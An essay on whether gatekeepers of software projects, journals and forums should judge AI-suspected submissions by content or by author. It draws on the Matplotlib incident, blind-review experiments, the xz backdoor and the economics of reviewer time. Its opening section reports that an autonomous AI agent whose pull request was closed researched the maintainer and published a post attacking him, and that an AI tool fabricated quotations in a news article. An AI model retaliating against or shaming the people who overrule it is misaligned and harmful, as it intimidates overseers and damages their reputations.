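# Judging contributions by author or by content when AI authorship is suspected

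## Gatekeepers, authorship and the case that posed the question

Software projects, academic journals and online forums rely on gatekeepers to decide which contributions to accept. These gatekeepers now receive many submissions that AI may have written, and they disagree about how to handle them. Some think they should judge a submission only by its content. Others first ask who or what sent it, and may decline to read further.

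A *gatekeeper* is anyone who decides whether to accept a *submission*, such as a code change, paper, bug report or post, into a shared body of work. Gatekeepers include code maintainers, journal editors, conference chairs and forum moderators. *Content-based judging* means deciding based on what a submission contains, regardless of who or what made it. *Author-based screening* means using facts about who or what made a submission to decide whether to accept it, or whether to look at it at all. Much of the pressure to screen comes from *AI slop*, low-value AI-generated material that people or programs send in large volumes. A gatekeeper who calls a submission slop is giving an opinion of the work, which doesn't prove who or what made it.

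### The Matplotlib case

In February 2026 the two approaches came into conflict publicly at Matplotlib, a volunteer-run library for drawing charts in the Python programming language. Its *maintainers* have the authority to accept or reject changes. Anyone can send them a *pull request*, a proposed change that they review before it enters the software.

One maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, had noticed that a function for joining arrays of numbers side by side ran slower than an equivalent pair of operations. He reported this in an issue, an entry in the project's public list of bugs and tasks, with measurements and a description of the fix. The issue carried the label "good first issue", which Matplotlib puts on easy tasks meant for newcomers.

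On 10 February an account named crabby-rathbun opened pull request 31132 in response to the issue. An *AI agent* ran the account and signed its blog posts "MJ Rathbun". An AI agent is a language model with access to software tools that can carry out a long series of actions without a person prompting each one. This one ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program for setting up such agents. According to *First Open Source Contribution* (Rathbun, 2026), the agent's first version used a script to replace all 52 uses of the slow function across 20 files. Matplotlib's automated tests failed almost at once, because the faster operations cannot combine a table with a single column as the slow function does. The agent then cut the change back to nine replacements (a post the next day mentions only three), and the tests passed. The benchmark time fell by 36%, from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds.

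Shambaugh closed the request the same Tuesday, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373*. His comment read in part, "this issue is intended for human contributors". Rathbun (2026), in *Two Hours of War*, logged what the agent did next. It complained that there had been no technical review, searched Shambaugh's history, and found that Matplotlib had merged at least seven of his own performance changes, including a 25% speedup. It then published a post of about 1,100 words accusing him of gatekeeping out of ego and insecurity, and linked to the post from the closed request. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *12th February 2026*, quoted the comment posted with the link: "Judge the code, not the coder. Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib."

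Longterm Wiki's *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned* preserves an apology, also dated 11 February. In it, the agent called its response "personal and unfair" and wrote that it should have asked for clarification. The original attack stayed online.

In his blog series *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh gave two reasons for closing the request. Matplotlib requires a human in the loop for new code, to spare its volunteer reviewers. The issue was also meant to give beginners practice, and he had spent longer writing it up for them than the fix would have taken. Fuqua's *Agentic Smack Down* quotes another Matplotlib developer, Tim Hoffmann, stressing the first reason: "Agents change the cost balance between generating and reviewing code."

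A third consideration, this one based on content, came up only after Shambaugh had closed the request, so it cannot have been the reason for the refusal. On further discussion, the maintainers decided that the speed gain was too fragile and machine-dependent to be worth having, and Shambaugh concluded that they would not have merged the code anyway. This counted against the idea in Shambaugh's own issue more than against the agent's work. A beginner who sent the same change would presumably have received the same answer, with some teaching along the way.

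The affair spread quickly, and the maintainers locked the thread, as NDTV reported in *AI Bot Tries To Publicly Shame Developer After Its Code Gets Rejected*. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw online sided with the agent, generally where people had followed a link straight to its blog. The technology site Ars Technica published an article about the case with quotations from Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up, and later retracted the article.

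Six days after the attack, the agent's operator came forward anonymously. According to the operator's account, which Shambaugh published, the agent had standing instructions to find bugs in scientific software, fix them, open pull requests and blog about the work. When the agent reported a maintainer's comment, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading the post before it went up. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent had acted without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator had directed the attack, and a 5% chance that a human had been posing as an AI.

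Shambaugh's best evidence is a log of activity from the account, which has since become inactive. He found that it had worked day and night for 59 hours and had published the attack eight hours in. A person could not keep that up without a break, so software was doing most of the work. But the log would look the same if the operator had prompted the attack with a single message in the eighth hour, and Willison noted that it is easy to prompt such an agent into this behaviour while staying in full control.

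### Where authorship can enter a decision

To open a pull request, a contributor copies the project's code, changes the copy and asks the project to adopt the change. Automated tests run on it. Then someone with commit rights (permission to alter the main code) reads the change, asks questions or requests revisions, and merges or closes the pull request. Matplotlib's *Pull request guidelines* encourage everyone with those rights to review and merge.

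A journal editor looks at a new paper first and can reject it without consulting anyone, which is called a *desk rejection*. The editor sends the remaining papers to outside specialists, whose reports inform a decision to accept, reject or ask for changes. Forums usually publish a post immediately, and a moderator looks at it only if a filter or a reader flags it, though some forums hold a newcomer's first posts for review.

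Facts about the author can matter before anyone looks at the content. Shambaugh, for example, closed pull request 31132 because an AI agent had submitted it. Similarly, an editor may desk-reject a paper because its author is a known fabricator, and a forum may hold posts from new accounts for review.

Authorship can also matter while the gatekeeper is judging a contribution. A reviewer who knows that a language model compiled a bibliography may check that each reference exists. A reviewer can also question the author. The Carpentries, which teaches computing skills to researchers, expects contributors to be able to answer questions about their work during review, according to its *Generative AI Contributions Policy*.

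After acceptance, someone has to repair a faulty change or correct a flawed paper, and someone receives the credit. A moderator may remove a post or ban its author. Most forum posts appear before a moderator reviews them, so most moderation happens at this stage.

A gatekeeper can consider authorship at one stage and ignore it at another. In double-blind journal review, for example, the editor knows the authors' names but the reviewers don't. "Judge the code, not the coder" could therefore mean that maintainers should read every submission, which would take much more of their time, or only that they should ignore a submission's origin once they have decided to read it.

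### Four meanings of "who made it"

The phrase "the coder" in the agent's slogan also lumps together at least four separate facts, and existing rules depend on different ones.

One is *origin*, meaning whether a human or a machine produced the work. The mid-2026 version of Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* applies this criterion to good first issues, where maintainers close AI-generated pull requests regardless of the code's quality or the sender's experience. In 2025 Matplotlib described these issues as well suited to newcomers but did not close them to AI.

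*Track record* is what the sender has done before. Under Python's *Guidelines for using AI tools*, Python's developers may block a contributor who repeatedly opens unproductive requests. They may also close any request that is not useful, "regardless of whether AI tools were used or not". Blocking is based on the contributor's history and closing on the request's content, so neither depends on origin. Having no record can also matter. Matplotlib asks first-time contributors to wait until maintainers have merged or closed their first request before opening another. This is a small *rate limit*, a cap on how many submissions one person may make in a period or have open at once.

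Another basis for judgment is *process*, meaning how someone made and checked the work. Matplotlib accepts AI output only if the contributor has verified it and fully understands it. A person who has tested a model's code line by line can meet that condition. The same concern could apply to someone who writes code by hand and never runs it, although Matplotlib's wording covers only AI output.

The last is *answerability*, meaning who will explain the work, fix it and take the blame if it goes wrong. The Carpentries always treat the person contributing as the originating author, fully responsible for the contribution, even if a model wrote all of it.

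In the Matplotlib case, all four facts counted against the request. A machine had produced the work, and the account was making its first contribution to the project. The agent had sent its first version without testing it, and by the operator's account no person was supervising closely. Nobody could find a person answerable for the work, either. In an interview with the actuary Jim Weiss (*The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, 2026), Shambaugh said that tracing the operator would have taken subpoenas to GitHub, which hosts the code, and then to an email provider. A maintainer who cared about only one of the four facts could still have closed the request, so the case doesn't show which of them ought to count.

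In other cases, the four tests give different results. A long-standing contributor may send AI-written code after testing it thoroughly, which fails the test of origin but passes the rest. If an anonymous human sends code that nobody has run, it passes only the test of origin. Matplotlib's maintainers do not seem to object to AI-written code in general. Shambaugh told Weiss that AI helps the team work faster and is good at routine code, provided that an expert guides it.

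### Levels of AI involvement

Submissions vary in how much AI contributed to them. A submission is *AI-assisted* if a person wrote it with AI help, and *AI-generated* if AI wrote most of it at a person's direction. It is *autonomous* if an agent produced and sent it without a person reviewing it.

Work is AI-assisted if a person composed it with an AI's help. If an AI composed it, the work is AI-generated when a person looked at it before submission and autonomous when nobody did, so two identical files can fall into different categories. If the operator's account is true, pull request 31132 was autonomous. Had the operator read and approved the code, the same change would have been AI-generated.

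Shambaugh told Weiss that the amount of slop reaching Matplotlib had grown several times over, and that most of it still came from people directing chatbots or agents. A ban on only autonomous submissions would not affect that majority.

Suppose a chemist writes a paper in Portuguese, has a model translate it and checks the English. The model produced every word the editor reads, but the chemist wrote the paper, so it is AI-assisted. Matplotlib permits translation of comments and descriptions provided the wording stays close to the original. This condition is sensible because a model that adds arguments or fills gaps is writing as well as translating.

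A human idea in AI prose is a harder case. Someone with a new argument gives a model five lines of notes and gets back a long essay. The essay is AI-generated by the definition, even though the valuable part, the argument, came from a person. That may hardly matter for a bug report, since the maintainers want to know about the bug, but it matters more for a literary magazine, where the prose is the contribution.

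Parts of one submission can also be at different levels. In February 2026, Golin (2026) proposed that NuttX, an operating system for small devices, adopt Matplotlib's AI policy, which by then banned posting AI-generated content through bots or agents. Another developer objected that people might write the code themselves and use AI to explain it to reviewers, especially if English was not their first language. The developer saw letting an agent send the result as a natural next step. Golin accepted AI help with the description as fair use but rejected the automated sending, which he called slop because no human was in the loop. His use of the word is broader than usual, since it would cover an excellent change sent by an agent.

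There is no clear boundary between AI-generated and AI-assisted code when a person rewrites a model's draft. Suppose a programmer asks a model for a function, then renames, reorders and replaces parts until little of the draft is left. The code becomes AI-assisted once the person has written most of what remains, but counting lines can't identify that point, because the programmer might retype everything and keep the model's method. Another programmer might spend a day testing the model's draft and change nothing. That code is still AI-generated, yet it may well be safer to merge than the first programmer's. A maintainer worried about bugs therefore learns more from how the code was written and tested than from whether it is classed as AI-generated or AI-assisted.

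A submission seldom shows how much AI was used to make it, so gatekeepers rely on *disclosure*, an author's statement of whether and how they used AI. Matplotlib's pull request form now has a space for it. Shambaugh had similar information in February, because the agent's website identified it as an agent. He told Weiss that he had been lucky to have it, and that the other clue, prose that did not sound human, would become less reliable with time.

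## The argument for judging the content alone

"Judge the code, not the coder" rests on an old argument about merit, which runs roughly as follows:

1. A gatekeeper's job is to let good work in and keep bad work out.
2. Whether a submission is good depends only on what it contains.
3. A competent reviewer can tell from the contents whether it is good.
4. So the gatekeeper has no reason to consider who or what made it.

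Some philosophers now apply this argument to journals. Hadsell et al. hold that journals should assess papers primarily on their excellence, not their authorship, and expect that many journals would then publish AI-written articles. In an essay carried in Your Democracy's *why reject the best?*, Peter Singer, who co-edits the *Journal of Controversial Ideas*, asks what a journal would lose by publishing an AI-written article that meets rigorous standards and discloses its origin.

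There are several possible objections to judging the content alone. Matplotlib reserves some easy tasks for teaching beginners, so its maintainers want more from those tasks than good code. The argument also assumes that someone has time to read every submission. Hadsell et al. do not assume this, and would require a human author to sponsor each AI-written paper, partly to limit the number of submissions. But much of the disagreement is about whether a contribution's quality depends only on the work itself, and whether reviewers can judge that quality from the work.

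### Universalism and the genetic fallacy

The best-known statement of the idea is in *The Normative Structure of Science*, where the sociologist Robert Merton (1942) described four norms that scientists hold each other to. One of them, *universalism*, is that scientists should test claims, "whatever their source", against impersonal criteria fixed in advance, namely whether they fit observation and what scientists have already confirmed. The claimant's race, nationality, religion, class and personal qualities should not count.

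Merton wrote during the Second World War, when Nazi physicists had been praising "Aryan" science and dismissing the rest. He replied that a Nuremberg decree could not invalidate the Haber process, the industrial method for making ammonia, which a chemist from a Jewish family had invented.

Read literally, "whatever their source" includes machines. Merton's second reason for universalism applies to them less well. He wanted scientific careers to be open to anyone with talent, because excluding able people slows the growth of knowledge. A language model has no career, although rejecting a true result from one would also slow the growth of knowledge. Merton's norm also governs whether to accept a claim and doesn't require anyone to read it.

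A related rule in logic textbooks is to avoid the *genetic fallacy*, the mistake of judging a belief by where it came from. If the cat is on the mat, the belief that it is there is true, even if a blow to the head caused the belief. But Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, pointed out that origins are sometimes good evidence. A belief is probably true if it came from a process that usually produces true beliefs, such as looking at a nearby object in daylight. An unreliable origin is weaker evidence that a belief is false. A toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random is unreliable, but half of its answers are right, so learning that a belief came from the toy doesn't make the belief likely to be false. Only a source that is wrong more often than right would do that, and Klement considers such sources rare.

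This seems to protect AI-written work from rejection for its origin alone, but Klement's example involves a single yes-or-no answer. A long proof or program has many parts, and one error can ruin it. If a source gets each step right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, a 200-step proof has only a 13% chance of being free of errors. A source that is quite reliable on single steps can therefore get most long works wrong. A maintainer who knows this about a particular model commits no fallacy in expecting its long submissions to fail, but would commit one by concluding, without looking at a particular submission, that it had failed.

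### What blind review experiments found

Journals have tried to put universalism into practice by hiding authors' names. *The changing forms and expectations of peer review* recounts that the *American Sociological Review* began asking authors in the 1950s to put their names on a detachable cover page. The practice spread from sociology to other social sciences and the humanities. Many other journals and conferences kept *single-blind* review, in which reviewers know the authors' identities but authors don't know the reviewers'.

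The computer science conference WSDM had always been single-blind when its programme chairs decided to test double-blind review. In *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) randomly divided the reviewers into two equal groups, only one of which could see authors' names and affiliations. Each of 500 papers went to two reviewers from each group, though 47 papers received only three reviews. The researchers used the blind reviewers' scores to estimate each paper's quality, then looked for cases where the other group was kinder than that estimate predicted.

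Reviewers who could see names favoured authors with status. The odds of a positive score were 2.10 times as high for papers with an author at Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook, 1.63 times as high for papers with a famous author and 1.58 times as high for papers with an author at one of the top 50 universities. The largest of these effects would raise a 25% chance of a positive score to 41%. Reviewers who could see names also volunteered to review fewer papers, about 20 each against 25 in the blind group, and leaned towards papers from top universities and companies.

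Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2019), in *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review*, found a weakness in the statistical test used on the WSDM data. Two blind reviewers of the same WSDM paper agreed only loosely (a correlation of 0.38), so their average score is a rough guide to quality. If papers from top companies really are somewhat better, the company's name carries information about quality that the score misses, and the test counts this as bias. In simulations with no bias, the test could report bias half the time or more, when it should have reported it at most 5% of the time. Stelmakh and colleagues did not claim that the WSDM result was wrong, only that the method could not rule out this explanation.

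An experiment with a single paper avoids the problem, because everyone judges the same text. In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) used a finance paper by two of the team, Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua. Smith was a Nobel laureate with about 54,000 citations, and Inoua was an early-career researcher at the same institute with 42. A journal editor invited about 3,300 researchers to review the paper and received 534 reports. Some reviewers saw only Smith's name, some only Inoua's and some neither.

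The cleanest comparison is among the 313 reviewers whose invitations named no author, since the name could not have influenced their decision to take part. Of those who saw Inoua's name on the manuscript, 65.4% recommended rejection, compared with 48.2% of those who saw no name and 22.6% of those who saw Smith's. Only 9.9% of reviewers would have accepted Inoua's version outright or after minor changes, versus 58.8% for Smith's.

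Results from other studies are more mixed. In an earlier experiment summarised by Tomkins and colleagues, the economist Rebecca Blank randomly assigned 1,498 *American Economic Review* submissions to single-blind or double-blind review. The type of review made no significant difference to authors at the top or bottom institutions, but those in the middle did better when reviewers knew who they were. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* covers 21,535 articles at 71 computer science conferences. Newcomers to a conference had a smaller share of its papers if reviewers could see names. That study compared existing conferences without random assignment, so newcomers may have submitted less often to the single-blind ones.

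No reviewer in these experiments was told that a machine had written something. The results still support hiding names, because the same manuscript should not fare three times worse under one name than another. But they count against the assumption that reviewers can recognize quality in the work. If the 313 reviewers had been able to judge the paper's merits from the text alone, the three rejection rates would have been about equal.

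A reviewer who can't check every step of a paper might sensibly give a Nobel laureate more benefit of the doubt. That justifies the difference in final recommendations, but it doesn't justify some of the detailed ratings as well. Reviewers who saw Inoua's name also gave the figures and supplementary material lower marks than those who saw no name, and anyone can assess a figure by looking at it.

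### How much the author adds after review

Suppose a reviewer has examined a submission completely. Learning who wrote it should then change nothing, because the author's skill could affect quality only through what ended up in the work. Similarly, a weather forecast is useful to someone deciding whether to take an umbrella, but not once they have looked outside and seen rain. Writing P(A | B) for the probability of A given B,

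P(good | content, author) = P(good | content).

Once a reader has taken in everything in the work that bears on its quality, knowing who wrote it adds no information about that quality. In the language of probability, the content *screens off* the author. Most reviewers have only partly checked the work, so the author's identity is still informative for them.

Take a review that passes all good work but also passes 20% of bad work. A trusted author sends 100 submissions, of which 90 are good. The review passes those 90 and 2 of the 10 bad ones, so 90 of the 92 accepted submissions, or 97.8%, are good. An unknown author also sends 100, of which 50 are good. The review passes those 50 and 10 of the bad ones, so only 83.3% of the accepted submissions are good. In general, if a share *p* of an author's work is good and the review passes a share *f* of bad work, the share of accepted work that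 is good is *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*). A stricter review narrows the gap between the authors:

| Bad work that passes review | Trusted author's accepted work that is good | Unknown author's accepted work that is good | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 points |
| 5% | 99.4% | 95.2% | 4.2 points |
| 1% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 0.9 points |

A gatekeeper who uses the strictest review can almost ignore who the author is. Under the loosest review, a gatekeeper who wants to be 95% sure would accept a trusted author's work and reject an unknown author's, even though both passed the same check.

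Even under the strictest review, the unknown author's accepted work is still bad about nine times as often as the trusted author's (0.99% against 0.11%). This difference hardly matters for a library that draws charts, but it may matter a great deal for software that controls access to other people's computers, where one bad change can do enormous damage.

The calculation also assumes that bad work from either author is equally easy to catch. If the unknown author's bad work is unusually polished and 60% of it passes, only 62.5% of that author's accepted work would be good. Fluent AI prose may have this effect. Matthew Sag, a law professor who read 60 to 80 submissions to two academic roundtables in a year, thought only one of them was pure AI slop. But in *The unwritten and the unread*, he also says that weak papers, and authors who had not read the relevant literature, used to be easier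 to spot. When bad work looks better, a reviewer has to check more of the content before the author's identity stops being useful evidence of quality.

In some fields nobody can check everything. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that expert authorship is stronger evidence than language model authorship that a text's view deserves thought. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) quotes him using this argument to defend journals that reject AI-written papers. He has a point, since even a reader who follows every step of an argument may not know of an objection that an expert would have noticed and answered. But such evidence seems better suited to deciding what to read first than to rejecting a paper that a referee has read and found good. Its strength also depends on how good the models are, so editors would have to keep reassessing it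 as the models improve.

### Proofs, data and hidden code

A computer-checked proof comes closest to being completely inspectable. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about how hard certain calculations are. It concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities computed from a square table of numbers with formulas that differ only in their plus and minus signs. A short series of additions and multiplications can compute the determinant. The conjecture was that the number of operations needed to compute the permanent of an n-by-n table eventually outgrows every polynomial in n, such as n² or n¹⁰.

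According to Aaronson (2026) in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic's proof shows that the permanent needs at least about exp(c(log n)^(4/3)) operations for some constant c, and OpenAI's proof gives a bound of the same form with 5/4 in place of 4/3. Any polynomial n^k equals exp(k log n), and (log n)^(4/3) eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of log n, so no polynomial number of operations is enough.

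张 (2026) reported in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* that both proofs come with versions for a proof checker. Anthropic used Lean, a program that tests each step of a proof against the rules of logic. 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology press, puts Anthropic's Lean code at about 73,000 lines and notes that the 70-page paper lists no human author. The article also explains that someone still has to read the theorem as stated in Lean, with its definitions and assumptions, and confirm that it is the theorem in the paper, but that is far less work than checking 73,000 lines.

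Once someone has checked the proof in Lean, knowing who wrote it adds almost nothing to a reader's grounds for thinking it correct. The theorem would be just as secure if these same files had come from a stranger, though mathematicians have usually had good reason to ignore strangers who send them proofs of famous conjectures. Lean doesn't settle whether a result is worth having, so experts still study the contents to judge that. Tom Gur of Cambridge, whom 张 quotes, thought the advance went far beyond mathematicians' previous techniques.

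Most submissions offer nothing like this, though the automated tests on a pull request are a weaker version of it. They caught the faults in the first version of the Matplotlib agent's change, but tests can find only the faults someone thought to test for.

Even a complete reading is not enough to detect invented data. If one chemist measures 40 samples and reports the results in a table, and another makes up the same 40 numbers, the two manuscripts could be identical. The first is good and the second worthless because only the first chemist did the experiment, which is a fact about how the authors produced the work. If an author has a history of fabrication, an editor has every reason to take it into account.

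Merton thought fraud was virtually absent from science because experts check one another's results. Such checking requires repeating the experiment, which reviewers rarely do before publication. Times Higher Education's *AI-based fake papers are a new threat to academic publishing* warns that fake research could get past overstretched reviewers and accumulate, and calls for safeguards that include tools for detecting AI authorship. Detecting AI authorship is different from detecting fake research, since a person can invent data without AI and a chemist can have a model write up a real experiment. Raw data, laboratory records and a named person who can answer questions about them would be more useful for detecting fake research.

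Malicious code is different again because the contributor has tried to hide the harmful instructions, though a reviewer could in principle find them in the submission. In the calculation above, the share of bad work that passes then depends on the author's intentions, which gives a maintainer a reason to want to know who is sending the code.

Knowing a contributor's track record may not help, though. XZ Utils is a set of file-compression tools found on most Linux systems. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending it useful changes, and over about two years gained the original maintainer's trust and the authority to publish new versions. Two versions released in early 2024 contained a backdoor that could have let an attacker run commands on many servers. Jia Tan had hidden part of it in files that looked like test data. The step that activated it was in the packages people downloaded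 but not in the public repository, where other developers would normally read the code. Andres Freund, a software engineer, discovered the backdoor in March 2024 after noticing that logins on his machine were taking about half a second longer than they should.

A policy of trusting contributors with a good record would have let the xz backdoor through, and that trust gave Jia Tan the power to release the software. A record is good evidence only if building it would take an attacker more effort than the attack is worth. AI agents that can produce useful small fixes may make such records easier to build. Reading the repository wouldn't have been enough to catch the backdoor either, so the main lesson for maintainers is to check that what they release matches what they have reviewed.

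### Rejecting bad AI writing for being bad

Kevin Munger, a political scientist and journal editor, has proposed a way for editors to reject poor AI-written papers without ruling on who wrote them. Munger (2026), in *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They’re Bad*, says that within two months three reputable journals asked him to review papers that were largely or substantially AI-generated. Each journal required authors to disclose AI use, but these authors had disclosed nothing or too little. When he complained, the editors said they would not act, and some said their publishers had forbidden them to enforce the policy.

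Munger's solution is aggressive desk rejection. He guesses that finding reviewers, waiting for their reports and reaching a first decision take an editor about 20 times as long as a desk rejection, not counting the reviewers' time. So he thinks editors should reject papers whose prose falls below academic standards, and they need not mention AI. His own journal is applying a similar rule to a special issue. Authors may use AI at every stage, as long as they verify and approve the output and it is good.

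Munger only partly supports judging content alone. He also finds it plausible that journals should run every article through Pangram, a commercial AI detector that he considers good enough for ordinary chatbot prose. Journals could then decide whether to accept papers that score 0%, 25% or 100% AI-generated. Any such limit would be author-based screening. He presents rejection for bad writing as a middle ground that he shares with a colleague, Drew Dimmery. Dimmery worries that journals would keep using a detector long after it had stopped working well.

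Rejecting papers for bad prose may not be neutral about authorship. Many editors now associate AI with one kind of bad prose, which the Chronicle of Higher Education's *AI Is Ruining Scholarship* (2026) describes as flat, precious, oily and boring. An editor who dislikes that style will reject many AI-written papers, but this alone does not show bias. If models produce more bad prose than people do, a fair rule will reject more of their work.

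The rule stops being neutral when an editor would have forgiven the same writing from a person. An editor might send a paper in clumsy English out for review because the results look interesting, and ask the author to tidy the language later. If the same editor desk-rejects an equally interesting paper because it sounds like a chatbot, the quality of the prose can't be the whole reason. Munger objects to having to engage with such text "as if it were human thought", which seems to be more than a complaint about style. An experiment like Huber and colleagues' could test this by giving editors the same text and telling only some of them that a model wrote it.

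Leaving AI out of the rejection letter is harmless if the prose really was the problem. But if the editor rejected the paper on suspicion of AI use, the author gets a false explanation and can't respond to the real one. A referee in Daily Nous' *If You Think You’re Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?* (2026) takes the safer approach of recommending rejection for faults of substance. The papers that strike this referee as AI-written tend to have serious faults of this kind, such as saying very little over many pages. The referee has not yet seen a good paper that looked AI-written, and is uneasy about rejecting one for its authorship.

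Such papers may become common. *The Age of Academic Slop is Upon Us* predicts that competent political scientists will use AI to write hundreds of papers that are methodologically sound, narrowly useful and mostly not very interesting. An editor who relied on bad prose to catch them would miss most of them. Rejecting one on its merits would require understanding it well enough to explain why its findings didn't matter, which takes much longer than noticing a bad paragraph.

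## Why cheap submissions overload reviewers

Reviewers have to spend their own time to judge a submission on its merits. This mattered less when writing a patch or a paper took much longer than reading one. AI has reduced the effort of producing work far more than the effort of checking it, which gives reviewers a reason to turn submissions away even if they don't object to AI authorship.

### What a submission costs each side

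Suppose someone is deciding whether to send a piece of work to a project. Let *p* be the chance of acceptance, *R* the value of acceptance to the sender and *c* the cost of producing the work, with *R* and *c* both measured in hours of the sender's time. Sending it pays if

*pR* > *c*.

If acceptance is worth 10 hours of work to a submitter and the chance of acceptance is 5%, the expected reward is worth half an hour. A submission is then worth sending if it takes ten minutes to produce, but not if it takes eight hours.

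If reviewers accept one submission in 20 and each review takes an hour, they spend 20 hours reviewing for every submission they accept. The senders of those 20 submissions spent a total of three hours and 20 minutes on them. The reviewing time per acceptance is *r*/*p*, where *r* is the time each review takes and *p* is the fraction of submissions accepted. Twenty hours would be well worth spending to get a serious security hole fixed, but far too much for a corrected comma.

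The cost of producing work also affects who bothers to send it. A submission pays only if *p* is greater than *c*/*R*, so expensive work comes mainly from people who expect to succeed. With the reward still at 10 hours and a review at one hour, the least promising submissions worth sending look like this:

| Cost of producing the work | Lowest chance at which sending pays | Review time per acceptance at that chance |
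|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 80% | 1.25 hours |
| 1 hour | 10% | 10 hours |
| 10 minutes | 1.7% | 60 hours |

Maintainers noticed when this sorting stopped. In *Open Source Maintainership in an LLM world*, Wiles (2026), who sits on the steering council of the web framework Django, recalls that contributors used to carve their pull requests "out of granite with a chisel", and that the effort kept numbers down. According to codenote's *How OSS Contribution Policies Changed in Response to AI Slop*, Mitchell Hashimoto, who created the terminal program Ghostty, said the project's bad pull requests had risen at least tenfold.

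The reward can also be a better chance of being hired, since GitHub displays people's contributions on their profiles and recruiters look at them. Neil (2026), in *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*, describes three pull requests from a stranger who had used Claude to correct spelling and grammar in code comments. The corrections were right, but he closed all three without comment. This can't have saved him much time. He wanted to lower *R* for the next sender by keeping the project's contributor list from becoming a reward for asking an AI to fix typos. He conceded that this might have been unreasonable.

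*Clarkesworld*, a science fiction magazine that pays by the word and takes submissions from anyone, faced this problem early. It closed to submissions in February 2023, after it began receiving hundreds of machine-written stories, and reopened the next month.

Senders can also misjudge *p*. Someone who believes a chatbot's claim to have found a critical flaw may think the chance of acceptance is excellent when it is zero. Such people mean well, and they will keep sending reports even when the true odds would deter a cynical sender.

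### Effort as a signal

Reviewers also lose information when submissions take little effort to produce. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence showed how a degree could raise someone's wages even if the course taught nothing useful. If studying is easier for able people than for others, only able people will find a degree worth getting, and employers can infer ability from it.

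A tailored application is evidence of competence only if it takes less competent applicants longer to write. Suppose programmers would spend up to 10 hours on an application that wins them a job. A programmer who understands the job can write one in two hours, while one who doesn't would need 12, so only the first will apply. Once a chatbot can write it for either of them in five minutes, both will apply, and the employer can't tell from the applications who understands the job.

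In *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), Galdin and Silbert studied applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers submit a short written proposal and a price. They used a language model to rate how closely each proposal fitted the job. Before chatbots were common, improving a proposal's tailoring by one standard deviation helped a worker's chances as much as bidding $26 less, on jobs where bids ran from $30 to $250. Tailoring reflected effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would complete the job. After chatbots spread, employers were willing to pay much less for tailoring, and tailoring no longer predicted completion. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, the better-tailored ones tended to have taken less effort.

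Galdin and Silbert then built a model of the earlier market and simulated it without written signals. In the simulation, employers hired the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Nobody has observed a shift of that size in actual hiring. The simulated employers lost little because they also paid lower wages, so the loss fell mainly on good workers. Employers could not rely on reputation instead, because workers' visible characteristics, including their record on the site, explained only about 3% of the variation in ability.

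Journal editors have used good prose as a similar shortcut. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) analysed about 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before journal review) from January 2018 to June 2024. They used a detector to estimate which abstracts a language model had helped to write, and measured the writing's complexity by sentence length and syllables per word. As a rough sign of quality, they checked whether a journal or conference had published each paper.

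More complex writing was associated with a better chance of publication among papers with no sign of AI help, but a worse chance among AI-assisted papers. The researchers found the same reversal in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference. Authors who adopted AI also posted 36% to 60% more papers, depending on the repository, so editors had more to read just when they could no longer rely on complex writing as a quick sign of quality.

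The study doesn't establish that AI caused the reversal. The detector probably missed authors who edited the model's text heavily, so the papers it flagged may over-represent careless users. Some reviewers may also have marked papers down for sounding like ChatGPT, which would make publication a poor measure of quality for these papers. The models are also old. But an editor who only wants to decide which papers to read first doesn't need to know the cause, because polish doesn't help with sorting if it no longer indicates quality.

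Polished prose was never a fair signal, because it takes more effort to write in a second language. Scientists with Asian names at Asian institutions gained most from AI, posting 43% to 89% more papers. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors who can't rely on prose will turn to authors' pedigrees instead. That would be a bad substitute, given how differently reviewers treated the same finance paper under Smith's name and Inoua's.

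A correct bug fix is useful even if it took ten seconds to write, unlike a cover letter, which is useful only for what it shows about the applicant and loses its value when anyone can produce one. A maintainer has reason to care how much effort went into a fix only while checking it takes a lot of work, because the contributor's effort then stands in for a check the maintainer hasn't made.

### Reviewers' time as a commons

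*AI Slop and the Software Commons* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) calls the overload a tragedy of the commons. The ecologist Garrett Hardin made that phrase famous in 1968 with the example of a pasture open to everyone. Each herder gets the whole benefit of adding another animal but bears only a small part of the damage from overgrazing, so the herders add animals until they ruin the pasture. In this case, the shared resource is reviewers' time. The ten-minute submission described earlier gives its sender an expected gain of 20 minutes but takes an hour of a reviewer's time, which the sender has no reason to consider.

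Baltes and colleagues draw on their earlier analysis of 1,154 Reddit and Hacker News posts in which developers discussed "AI slop". One team reported 30 pull requests a day for six reviewers. People who use the word "slop" already have a complaint, so the posts are better evidence of what the burden is like than of how common it is.

Accurate submissions can also use up reviewers' time. A duplicate report of a real bug is correct but adds almost nothing. Different people ran the same AI tools on the Linux kernel and reported the same bugs to its security mailing list. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, called the list "almost entirely unmanageable".

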